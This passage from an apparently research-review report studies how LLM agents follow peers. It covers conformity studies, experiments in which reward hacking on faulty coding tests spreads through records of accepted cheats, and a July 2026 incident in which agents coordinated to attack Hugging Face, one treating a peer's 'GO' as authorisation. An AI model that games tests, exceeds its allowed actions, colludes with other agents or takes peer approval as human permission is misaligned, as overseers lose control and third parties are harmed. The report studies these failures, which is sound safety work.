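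The most worrying difference was that the models recovered from a bad start less reliably than people did. Hashemi and colleagues split each group's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half agreed better with the independent ranking. In the human study, the later half did better in 15 of 16 groups. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence, so good songs that had started badly were recovering. Among the models, agreement rose in some groups and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The model groups might have recovered over a longer run, but 720 agents were not enough.

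One plausible reason is that the people's tastes were stronger and more varied, and varied preferences can keep choices informative. A few lines about age and favourite music may not give copies of one model nearly as much variety. The listeners also heard the songs, while the agents only read the words.

Models that reason at length before answering stayed closer to independent choice. The other models diverged from it 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability also tended to herd less, but Hashemi and colleagues point out that herding less did not reliably lead to self-correction.

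Hashemi and colleagues call these episodes "runaway cascades", using "cascade" more loosely than economists do. Popularity still correlated with independent appeal in every model, so private evidence still mattered. The groups were herds whose choices had drifted away from what their members would have chosen alone. It is unclear whether any agent's own taste had stopped affecting its choice, because nobody reran the same agent with the same counts and different tastes.

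The design partly resembles the payments log. Only a recommendation changed a song's count, so agents could not tell a song that hundreds had read and rejected from one that nobody had opened. An agent could also recommend only the four songs it had picked, so a song that no agent picked could not gain recommendations, however good it was. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the groups diverged less, but the general pattern remained.

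### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between these results must come from the task, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 took part in both the tasks with stated accuracies and the song experiment. GPT-4o was among the most reliable models in the tasks with stated accuracies, yet both models departed from their independent choices of songs once they could see the counts.

The most obvious difference is that the trading prompt gave the model a number for its own evidence. A model that knows its signal is right 70% of the time can multiply 0.7 by 100 and stop there, and Hansen and Lee found that the models mostly did this. The earlier trades came with no such number, and working out their value as evidence takes several more steps. The song prompt didn't indicate how far an agent should trust its own liking for a title such as "Moonlight Laundry", but it gave the recommendation count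 as a plain number that was easy to compare. In both experiments the models seem to have relied on the information that was easiest to use. This is a conjecture, but one could test it by giving the song agents a number for their own taste, or by hiding the accuracy of the trading signal.

Songs are also a matter of taste, and other evidence suggests that models readily follow others on such questions. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, gave five models the same choices as the people in two surveys, each of about 280 people. In one survey, they chose between energy policies that differed in cost, timing, the percentage of peers who supported them, and other respects. Peer support accounted for 13% of what drove the human choices. It accounted for 24% to 51% for four of the models, and slightly less than the human figure for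 the fifth, a small version of GPT-5. In the other survey, about messaging apps, all five models gave more importance than people did to how many friends already used an app.

Following others is not necessarily a mistake in these cases. A messaging app is more useful if one's friends have it. Hashemi and colleagues asked their agents whether they would recommend a song to others, not whether they liked it. An agent trying to recommend songs people will enjoy has good reason to look at what earlier agents recommended. The people in the Music Lab were downloading songs for themselves, so the counts were less relevant to them. This difference could explain part of the gap between models and people, and it would mean that some of the models' herding is a kind of inference about human wishes.

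The length of the record matters too. The doctors and lawyers in the first experiment saw at most three opinions, and a round of trading had eight turns. In a song group, each of 720 agents added to the counts that the next one saw. Suppose two songs are equally good and each agent has a 60% chance of recommending whichever is ahead. Such an agent would hardly look like a follower in a single test. But after 720 agents, nearly every group would split about 60 to 40, with half the groups favouring each song. Independent agents would usually end within four percentage points of an even split.

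Tests on single agents can predict how a group will behave, but only if the tests cover the right variables. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) built networks of 1,000 agents, all running on the small model mistral:7b. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. Before predicting what a network would do, they put the same question to single agents 200 times for each combination of accounts followed and accounts that had shared the post. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it. When 20 of 100 had shared it, which is the same proportion, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

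Predictions that used only the proportion went wrong, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. Predictions that also used the number of contacts closely matched the full simulations, including the point at which a post suddenly spread through most of the network. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that this is to be expected with agents that have no memory and respond only to the prompt. Agents with long contexts of their own would be harder to predict. Still, the result suggests that a test with a log of ten payments may be a poor guide to how the same agent would treat a log of a hundred, even if the share of entries without a question is the same.

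Newer and more capable models may behave differently, though not always by herding less. In the song experiment, the stronger models stayed closer to their independent choices. In the trading experiment with a fixed price, a better reasoner ought to have followed the others more often, because following was profitable. This requires working out what others know from what they do, a skill Galanis (2026) studied in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. In each market, three agents held separate pieces of information that together settled a yes-or-no question, and they traded a security whose value depended on the answer.

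In the two easier versions, the price in the median market implied near certainty in the correct answer. In a harder version it implied a 73% chance, and in the hardest 50%, which is no better than a guess. The hardest version required more than two levels of reasoning about what others knew about each other, and most people also fail at roughly that level. When Galanis repeated the experiment with three leading models from spring 2026, they did better in every version except the hardest, where they only became less confident in wrong answers.

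An agent reading a log needs a similar skill to recognise which of the earlier choices were copies. Many models can probably do this in a simple case if they reason about it. In a real log, where agents started at different times and saw different entries, models may just count the choices instead. None of the cascade experiments above tested this directly, so it is unclear how prone language models are to naive inference. The models in those experiments are also all older than the strongest ones in use at the end of 2026.

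### Who the other agents are

In theory, a majority should influence an agent only to the extent that its members are well informed and independent of one another. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether who the members are also affects how much models conform. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to science and logic, and showed them the answers of seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group.

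These are averages over three ways of dividing the groups, one of which was arbitrary. Telling a model that it belonged to Group Blue and its peers to Group Green reduced conformity to 4.2%. People show a similar but much stronger pattern. In a classic experiment that Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, 32% of people's answers conformed when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when the majority came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

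A single dissenter who gives the correct answer usually makes it much easier for people to resist a wrong majority. For the models, a dissenter from the majority's own group made no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4%. If a lone agent of another make warned the rest of a mistake, it might therefore do more harm than good, at least among models that answer immediately.

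Most of these effects shrank when the models reasoned before answering. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and which group the majority belonged to no longer made a significant difference on average. This may be why the nine models in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, which all reasoned step by step, gave the same weight to advice from humans as to advice from AI systems. They had also been told that all the advisers were equally accurate, so they had less reason to treat a label as a clue to accuracy.

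Of these effects, that of model family matters most for the payments log. Without reasoning, models conformed in 16.4% of trials when the wrong majority supposedly came from their own family and in 6.9% when it came from GPT models. Agents that run on the same model tend to share errors, so it would make more sense for them to conform less to their own family. A purchasing agent with this bias would be most easily swayed by refusals from its own family, which are the least informative.

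### What songs and urns cannot show

None of these experiments involved a human who could have approved or stopped the agent's action. This matters partly because developers train models on when to check with the people they work for, whereas a model is unlikely to have come out of training with firm views on 48 new songs. An agent with a strong habit of asking might ignore a log of forty payments made without asking, even if it readily followed recommendation counts. But developers also train agents to finish tasks without bothering anyone unnecessarily, and such a log could reinforce that habit. The song results do not show which habit would be stronger.

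The record is also much easier to interpret in the laboratory. An urn player knows that the others saw balls from the same urn and wanted to guess correctly, and a recommendation for a song means that some agent thought it worth recommending. A purchasing agent first has to guess why the earlier agents did not ask, and a model that weighs stated accuracies almost perfectly may still be poor at this.

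The agents in these experiments also could not consult anyone who knew the answer. The experiments therefore mostly leave out the imbalance between asking a manager, which brings a reply, and not asking, which brings none. The song experiment contains a mild version of this imbalance, since agents learned nothing about lyrics they had not opened, but the choice between recommending one song or another was otherwise symmetric. Its results therefore give little idea of how much longer a mistaken habit of not asking would last than a mistaken habit of asking.

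Most of these experiments cannot separate inference from conformity. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in all its recorded chains of reasoning about songs, but it could have done so because popular songs are probably good or because it tends to go along with others. The trading experiment comes closest to separating the two, because it defines exactly when following is justified, and the models in it rarely followed others.

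A direct test would not be hard to design. An experimenter could give copies of a purchasing agent either the email that complains about needless questions or the contract note that calls for them. Each copy would also see a log of zero, two, ten or forty earlier payments, all made without asking a question. If agents with the note stopped asking when the log was longer, the log would be outweighing their private evidence. Some copies could learn that the earlier agents had decided by tossing a coin, and others could get a clear message from the manager. The next section covers experiments on whether rule-breaking spreads between agents. They are closer to this test than the song and urn experiments are, because an agent can follow its peers only by doing something it should not.

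## Experiments on whether rule-breaking spreads between agents

A purchasing agent that skips a question breaks no explicit rule. Several experiments from 2026 tested a harder case, in which an agent's instructions forbid something and the agent can see that others did it anyway. The agent might take their violations as a sign that the people in charge don't mind, or it might just copy a method that worked. These experiments are hard to interpret largely because it is hard to tell which of the two happened.

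In most of these experiments, the violation is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems, makes this easy to detect. One test in each problem requires a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. An honest agent reports the fault or submits code that fails the test, while a cheating agent finds some way to make the test pass.

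### A shared record of accepted cheats

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used these problems in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions before running it. The first 14 used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the last three added other models. The instructions always forbade cheating on the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task, so every agent had an honest alternative to cheating.

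Agents in teams could also open a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The system automatically marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. Since honest code always failed the faulty test, the file showed cheating code as accepted and honest code as rejected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of agents in teams of 4 and 16 cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. These two groups also differed in other ways, but lone agents who had not read the sentence rarely cheated either.

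Once a teammate's accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. These figures probably overstate the effect. The record in that experiment contained whatever the other agents had really done, so chance did not decide who saw a cheat. Some problems may be more tempting than others, and on those both the first cheat and the later ones would be more common. In a later experiment Vaid planted the cheats, which removes this objection, and the effect was still large:

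| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat by a teammate had most of the effect. It multiplied GPT-5.6 Terra's odds of cheating by nearly seven, while the next two together multiplied them by only about one and a half. If agents had treated each cheat as a separate and equally strong reason to cheat, three would have raised the rate to about 98%, but it reached only 68%. Perhaps the agents discounted the later cheats as copies, which would be the opposite of naive inference. But there are other possible explanations. One example is enough to show an agent how to cheat, and on some problems agents may refuse to cheat no matter how many teammates do.

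Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The share was 44% among those with a cheating neighbour and 2% among those without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

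### Permission or a working method

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission by showing what the group or the system tolerates. It may also supply a method, because it is working code for a problem on which every honest attempt fails. The conditions below, all with GPT-5.6 Luna, partly distinguish these explanations. The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

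| Teammate's cheat in view | Sentence about acceptance | Labels on the code | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No | Yes | None | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Yes | No | No | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Yes | No | Yes | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 81 of 84 (96%) |

In the second row, agents had no cheat to copy, but many worked one out as soon as they learned how acceptance worked. The third row is harder to explain by permission, because the only sign of approval was that a teammate had cheated.

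Changing only the label is a better test, because the code stays in view and the method stays available. The odds of an agent copying a cheat were about 22 times as high when the record showed it as accepted as when it was shown as rejected, shown as accepted and then reversed, or left unlabelled. Adding one line about an audit reversing the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. However, that line also mentioned a penalty for the cheating teammate, so some agents may have stopped copying to avoid a penalty, without changing their minds about what people allow.

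Yet most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. If they had been looking only for permission, a rejection should have made them less likely to cheat than agents who saw no cheat, so the code itself must have influenced them too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

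A different edit comes closer to testing beliefs about human wishes. Vaid left the accepted cheat in place and added a note admitting that the test was faulty. The cheat still worked and was still labelled as accepted, but the cheating rate fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents may have cheated because they thought somebody wanted that test to pass, and stopped when they learned that it was a known mistake. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record was only for information made little difference (80% instead of 86%).

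When an honest teammate posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 of 84, although agents could still copy the cheat. An endorsement from the cheater had no effect. The warning worked far less well when the record had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. If agents had used the record only as a source of code, the label should not have mattered so much. They seem to have given more weight to the system's verdict than to a teammate's opinion, which is reasonable for an agent trying to work out what the system's builders want.

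Vaid also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using a probe, a simple detector trained here to recognise the pattern that appeared when a prompt said cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49. Those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, and the margins of error overlap. The record therefore registered partly as permission, but most of the effect appeared without any label. The probe may also react to the sight of cheating itself.

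Even a clear permission effect would not show whose permission the agents had in mind. The labels came from an automatic check, so an agent could conclude from them that the people running the project tolerate cheating, or only that cheating passes the check. Only the first conclusion is about human wishes. Some agents cheated without having seen any cheating or approval. After seeing six honest teammates fail, which suggested that honest work would not pass the test, 14% cheated, compared with none of the agents with an empty record.

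The form of a cheat also affects how often agents copy it, which supports the method explanation. Vaid found that agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. The researchers trained small models until they cheated, then gave the code those models wrote for other tasks to fourteen models without that training, as reference material. One type of cheat looked like ordinary testing code and the other looked out of place. With three examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69% of its submissions after seeing the ordinary-looking type and 21% after seeing the other. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 52% and 18%. Both types had passed the same check, so a difference in permission cannot easily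 explain the gap.

GPT-5.5 copied each type in at most 1% of cases. Hu and colleagues caution that a low rate can mean a model failed to recognise or reproduce the trick, rather than refused to use it. Such a failure is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments, because the model identified and reported the faulty test every time.

More examples sometimes had a large effect. Qwen3-235B cheated in 9% of submissions after three examples of the first type and in 41% after ten. All ten came from one source agent, so the last seven added little evidence about what people allow. The model may have treated them as new evidence anyway, or it may just have learned the method better.

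In some chains of agents, cheating continued after its original source had left. When Gemini 3.1 Pro passed code to copies of itself, the justifications for one cheat became more frequent and more persuasive as the chain grew longer. Recording agents' reasons is therefore not always safer than recording only their choices, at least when agents invent the reasons afterwards.

### A teammate who admits to cheating

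Agents responded much less to their peers in an experiment by criminologists and computer scientists (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026). *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* tests an old theory that people learn from their companions both how to break rules and how to justify it. The theory is hard to test on people because they choose their own friends, but an experimenter can assign an AI agent's companions at random.

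The experimenters put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three and added a fourth member to each team, which they controlled. Each agent had a different impossible coding task and instructions to work alone. In the prompt, the experimenters also told each agent that this was its fourth attempt and that the team lead had criticised the first three. After all three agents had run their tests once, the fourth member either announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone does so, announced that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or stayed silent.

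| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All agents | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

A cheating peer raised cheating by only about three percentage points, compared with 40 to 80 points when Vaid planted a single accepted cheat. The effect was small partly because four of the seven models either always or never cheated when the peer was silent, so a cheating peer had little chance to change the average. Among the other three, cheating rose from 80% with a silent peer to 88% with a cheating one, and fell to 64% with an honest one.

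The two studies also gave agents different instructions. Vaid explicitly banned all the usual ways of cheating on the tests and told agents what to do instead. Ozer and colleagues forbade only changes to the test file, so agents could cheat in other ways without disobeying an explicit instruction. Their instructions also put agents under pressure by mentioning three failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was in both studies, cheated in every case under Ozer and colleagues' looser instructions. Under Vaid's stricter ones it cheated in fewer cases, so its rate could still rise after a cheat was accepted.

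The timing of the message also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cheated by its first test run in 86% of cases, before the fourth member posted anything, and it never opened the message. Kimi had cheated by that point in 68% of cases, but DeepSeek and Qwen had in only 20%, and the behavior of those two models shifted most in the expected direction. Timing does not explain Gemini's results. It had seldom cheated by its first run and nearly always read the message, but it still ended up cheating almost every time. In Vaid's main experiments, by contrast, the record was available from the start.

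The experiments also differed in what agents saw from their peers. Vaid's agents could read working code, marked as accepted by the system. Ozer and colleagues gave theirs one sentence about somebody else's task, with only the cheater's word that cheating was normal. That sentence should have less effect, whether rule-breaking spreads because peers seem to show that it is permitted or because they show how to do it.

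The claim that cheating was normal spread more than cheating itself. Among agents that cheated, the share that called it normal or common practice rose from 3.4% with a silent peer to 13.7% with a cheating one. In DeepSeek it rose from 2.1% to 35.6%. Agents wrote of "the team norm" or "the team's established practice", although they had heard from only one teammate. They seem to have inferred what was acceptable from very little evidence. Most of these agents would probably have cheated anyway, so in many cases the peer may have given them an excuse rather than a reason to cheat. A team's norm can also differ from what the people in charge want.

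An honest peer had a larger effect than a cheating one. The honest peer may have shown the agents that they could leave a test failing and say so, an option missing from the prompt. But two-thirds of the overall reduction in cheating came from DeepSeek, and an honest peer did not reduce cheating in 60 extra teams that mixed models from different companies.

Ozer and colleagues told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat, expecting this to discourage forbidden talk about tasks. Instead, the share of agents who talked about their task rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to the team lead. The agents may have seen the auditor as someone they could tell about the problem. If so, a sign that a human is listening could make some agents more likely to ask.

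### What happened to those who broke the rule

Another study used an agent much like the purchasing agent. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's procurement chatbot and recommended a supplier of printer toner. The prompt mentioned a state environmental regulation covering purchases over 1,000 dollars from suppliers without a certificate. The cheapest supplier charged 2,800 dollars and had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged 5,200. In some trials, the employee's request ended with news about a similar order by the company's Austin office. The percentages below are averages over the twelve models:

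| News about the other office | Certified supplier, no fine mentioned | Certified supplier, small and unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 45% |
| It used an uncertified supplier and had no trouble | 52% | 30% |
| It used an uncertified supplier and paid a fine | 92% | 80% |
| It used a certified supplier and passed an audit | 91% | 71% |

The other office broke the rule in both the second and third rows, yet compliance moved in opposite directions. The models were therefore responding to the consequences, as an agent drawing inferences should, and not just copying the other office. But much of what they could infer concerned the risk of a fine. An office's escape from an audit is evidence that audits are rare, and only weak evidence that anyone approves of what the office did. News of what happened to the other office had a statistically significant effect in only two of the twelve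 models.

The news about the compliant office mentioned that the legal department was happy, which is direct evidence of what some people in the company wanted. Direct permission had an even stronger effect. When no fine was mentioned, a manager's note authorising the bot to use whichever supplier made the most sense cut average compliance from 70% to 17%, though a manager may not have the authority to waive a state regulation.

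All these figures come from prompts that described the regulation without stating that the company must follow it. When the prompt stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, every model complied in at least 83% of trials, and most complied in all of them. Agents probably look to others more when a rule is ambiguous. However, the "peer" in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment was an office of people, so the results may not apply to agents that read a log of other AI agents' choices.

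A payments log usually contains even less information than the employee's news did, because it doesn't record whether the manager later complained or reversed the payment. An agent that takes the lack of a recorded objection as approval makes the same mistake as a bot that assumes an unaudited purchase was permitted.

### Groups that settle on what their members would not choose

The experiments so far measured how one agent reacts to others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied which opinions whole groups end up holding. They gave nine models a hundred pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects from immigration to cats and dogs. In a typical run, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two opinions in a pair. The experimenters repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it all the others' opinions and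 asked which opinion it wanted to support.

One formula described the answers well for almost all models and opinions. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion is

½ [1 + tanh(c(m + h))]

Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 if everyone opposes it to 1 if everyone supports it, h is the model's own leaning, and c is how strongly the model follows the majority. This c is the paper's β, which is unrelated to the human-error parameter. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

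Suppose c is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent then chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 4% of the time when everyone else holds the second opinion. A large group that starts evenly divided will settle with about 99% holding the first opinion. If nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, about 94% will keep holding it, although each agent leans toward the first. The group can stay with the second opinion only if the majority's pull is strong enough compared with the agents' own leaning. When c is 2, this is no longer possible once h exceeds about 0.27.

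De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs were inside the trap for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They could also push a group into the trap with temporary pressure. In one case, they added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, and the group kept the new opinion after those agents left.

Calling these states misaligned overstates the result, since the word here means only that a group holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach if its opinions started evenly split. No agent broke a rule or had a human to consult. The models answered with little or no reasoning, and the only evidence in the prompt was the list of other agents' opinions. Strictly speaking, the groups were herds, not information cascades, because each agent could still go against the majority.

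The result still suggests that testing a single agent can give a misleading picture of how a group will behave. An agent that asks the manager 69% of the time when the log is evenly mixed may seem fairly safe, but a group of such agents could almost stop asking if they followed the same formula. Contact with badly behaved agents may also change a model more broadly. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) found that two of four models scored markedly higher on anti-social traits after games that included a malicious player.

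### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown agents a record of others declining to ask a human and then measured whether they ask. *The Troy Moment* (2026) comes closest. It gives agents impossible tasks, lets them escalate to a human, refuse or stop, and shows some of them a precedent set by a peer. Fable, an Anthropic model, did not treat the precedent as authorisation. In one set of runs, it turned to a human mainly when it had seen the precedent, so a peer's example may prompt some agents to ask. But the paper mainly studies whether agents cross a boundary, not whether they stop asking after seeing peers repeatedly fail to ask.

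Two other studies measure requests for human help, but neither shows the agent whether its peers asked for help. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), an agent working as an auditor can refer a matter to a more senior colleague when a peer, a partner or a chief financial officer presses it to change an estimate. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) finds that an agent guarding restricted data tends to repeat its own earlier action, including when that action was to ask for help.

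In one respect a direct test would be easier to interpret than the coding experiments. Nobody needs to learn how to skip a question. If agents asked less often after reading a log of payments made without one, the method explanation could hardly account for it. The test outlined earlier, which sets a contract note against logs of different lengths, could use these versions of the log:

| What the log shows | What the experimenter learns from it |
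|---|---|
| No payments | How often the model asks by itself |
| Twenty payments, with nothing about questions | Whether it is enough to know that such payments are common |
| Twenty payments, each made after asking | Whether agents follow a record of asking just as readily |
| Twenty payments, each made without asking | Whether agents follow a record of refusing to defer |
| Twenty payments without asking, in a week when nobody could reach the manager | Whether agents discount refusals that say nothing about her wishes |

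All the logs with payments should show the same amounts, suppliers and results. The agent should also read the log before it makes any decision, or the test would repeat the timing problem that Ozer and colleagues ran into.

Each model needs its own baseline. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the threshold at which a model hands a decision to a human differs by 38 percentage points between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, and that this difference could not be predicted from their size. The experimenter could adjust the payments until each model asks about half the time when the log is empty, so that the rate of asking has room to rise or fall.

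The manager's availability has to stay fixed too. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the right choice for an agent depends on how much attention the human can spare and on what the other agents need from her. An agent that sees a log full of payments made without questions might infer that she is busy and stop asking to save her time, without believing that she dislikes questions. Every prompt should therefore say that she is free and usually answers within minutes, except in the version where nobody could reach her.

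To separate inference from conformity, the experimenter could ask each agent, after it decides, how likely it is that the manager wanted to be asked. If agents are drawing inferences, their estimates should fall as they ask less often. If they stop asking but still believe she wants to hear from them, they are following the group for some other reason. Models do not always report their reasons accurately, so the version in which nobody could reach the manager is an important second check.

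Another experiment could use many separate groups and let each group's log grow from its agents' choices. Rerunning each decision with the opposite private hint would show when a cascade begins. Including the manager's replies in the log for half the groups would test whether a mistaken habit of not asking lasts longer than a mistaken habit of asking.

These tests would not need an unusual number of agents. With 84 per condition, as in most of Vaid's experiments, they would detect a drop from 50% to 30% in the share of agents that ask for approval nearly four times out of five. Detecting a drop to 40% as reliably would take nearly 400 per condition. Until someone runs one, the closest real case is the incident of July 2026, in which agents saw others act without approval but there was no comparison group.

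## What happened when OpenAI's agents found one another in July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of its agents. It used exercises from a set called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to contact one another on an improvised message board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack it, and the attack was not part of their exercises.

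Two accounts of the agents' behaviour came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on the messages and on records of about 1,300 agents' actions and written reasoning. The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The other account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied a longer technical report.

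The attack grew quickly on 11 July, after one agent showed the others that it could get data out of Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them soon joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. The agents' reasoning suggests that most of them knew humans did not want this, so they can't have joined because the others' choices convinced them that humans did. Without that reasoning, their choices could be mistaken for an information cascade.

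### Why the agents joined

Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a shortcut to the secret strings, but they believed that the scorer, the program that graded them, would reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several:

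| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent, or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
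| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

Of the four reasons for following other agents, copying a method that worked fits these motives best. The agents already wanted to cheat, and the first success against Hugging Face gave them a promising new way to do it. The timing also fits, since hundreds of agents switched to the attack after a second agent repeated that success and shared the method. However, no agent had yet passed an exercise by attacking Hugging Face. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something worth sharing.

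Few agents seem to have feared losing out if others acted first. One considered keeping a method to itself for a while, in case a rush of other agents using it led someone to close the gap. More often, joining was more attractive when others took part, because agents could get further by pooling their discoveries than by working alone. This resembles the supplier discount in the multi-agent off-switch game, where an agent's payment is worth more if another agent also pays.

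Conformity is harder to judge. Some agents joined a team without much thought about whether this would help with their own exercise, and one wrote, "We should obey collective." But many also wanted to help their peers, which is a different motive from wanting to copy them. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. One had promised to do this and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut was against it, but that fairness and the value to the others favoured going ahead. An agent that only wanted to fit in would have had little reason to sacrifice its own run while most others continued theirs.

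This willingness to help surprised people who study such systems. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists it among the things she did not expect when she began the investigation, and adds that agents did not try to free-ride on the others' work. Alex Mallen, a researcher not involved in the investigation, says in Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* that he would not have expected it from agents a year earlier. OpenAI thinks the models learned to collaborate in training that had them share work through an official tool, and kept doing so in settings without one.

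### Permission from humans and permission from peers

The instructions made clear that an agent should use only the intended flaw, so agents had much less to infer about human wishes than in the payments example. Wijk and colleagues searched the records of samples of 10 to 30 agents for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. They found many such signs, and no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its exercise. The samples were small. If one agent in twenty had reached that conclusion, a random sample of 30 would still include none of them about a fifth of the time.

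The list of motives also doesn't show whether an agent believed humans would tolerate the attack. An agent that believed this would still need a reason to take part, and the labels describe that reason.

The agent that cited its peers as a justification had just written that the attack was "outside intended scope". It went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So it had already concluded that the attack was outside what humans intended before it mentioned its peers. It may have taken their behaviour as a sign that nobody would enforce the limit, but it didn't write that.

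Some agents looked to one another for permission. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, writing, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent responded, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. It had correctly worked out what the user wanted, but then accepted approval from a peer that had no authority to give it.

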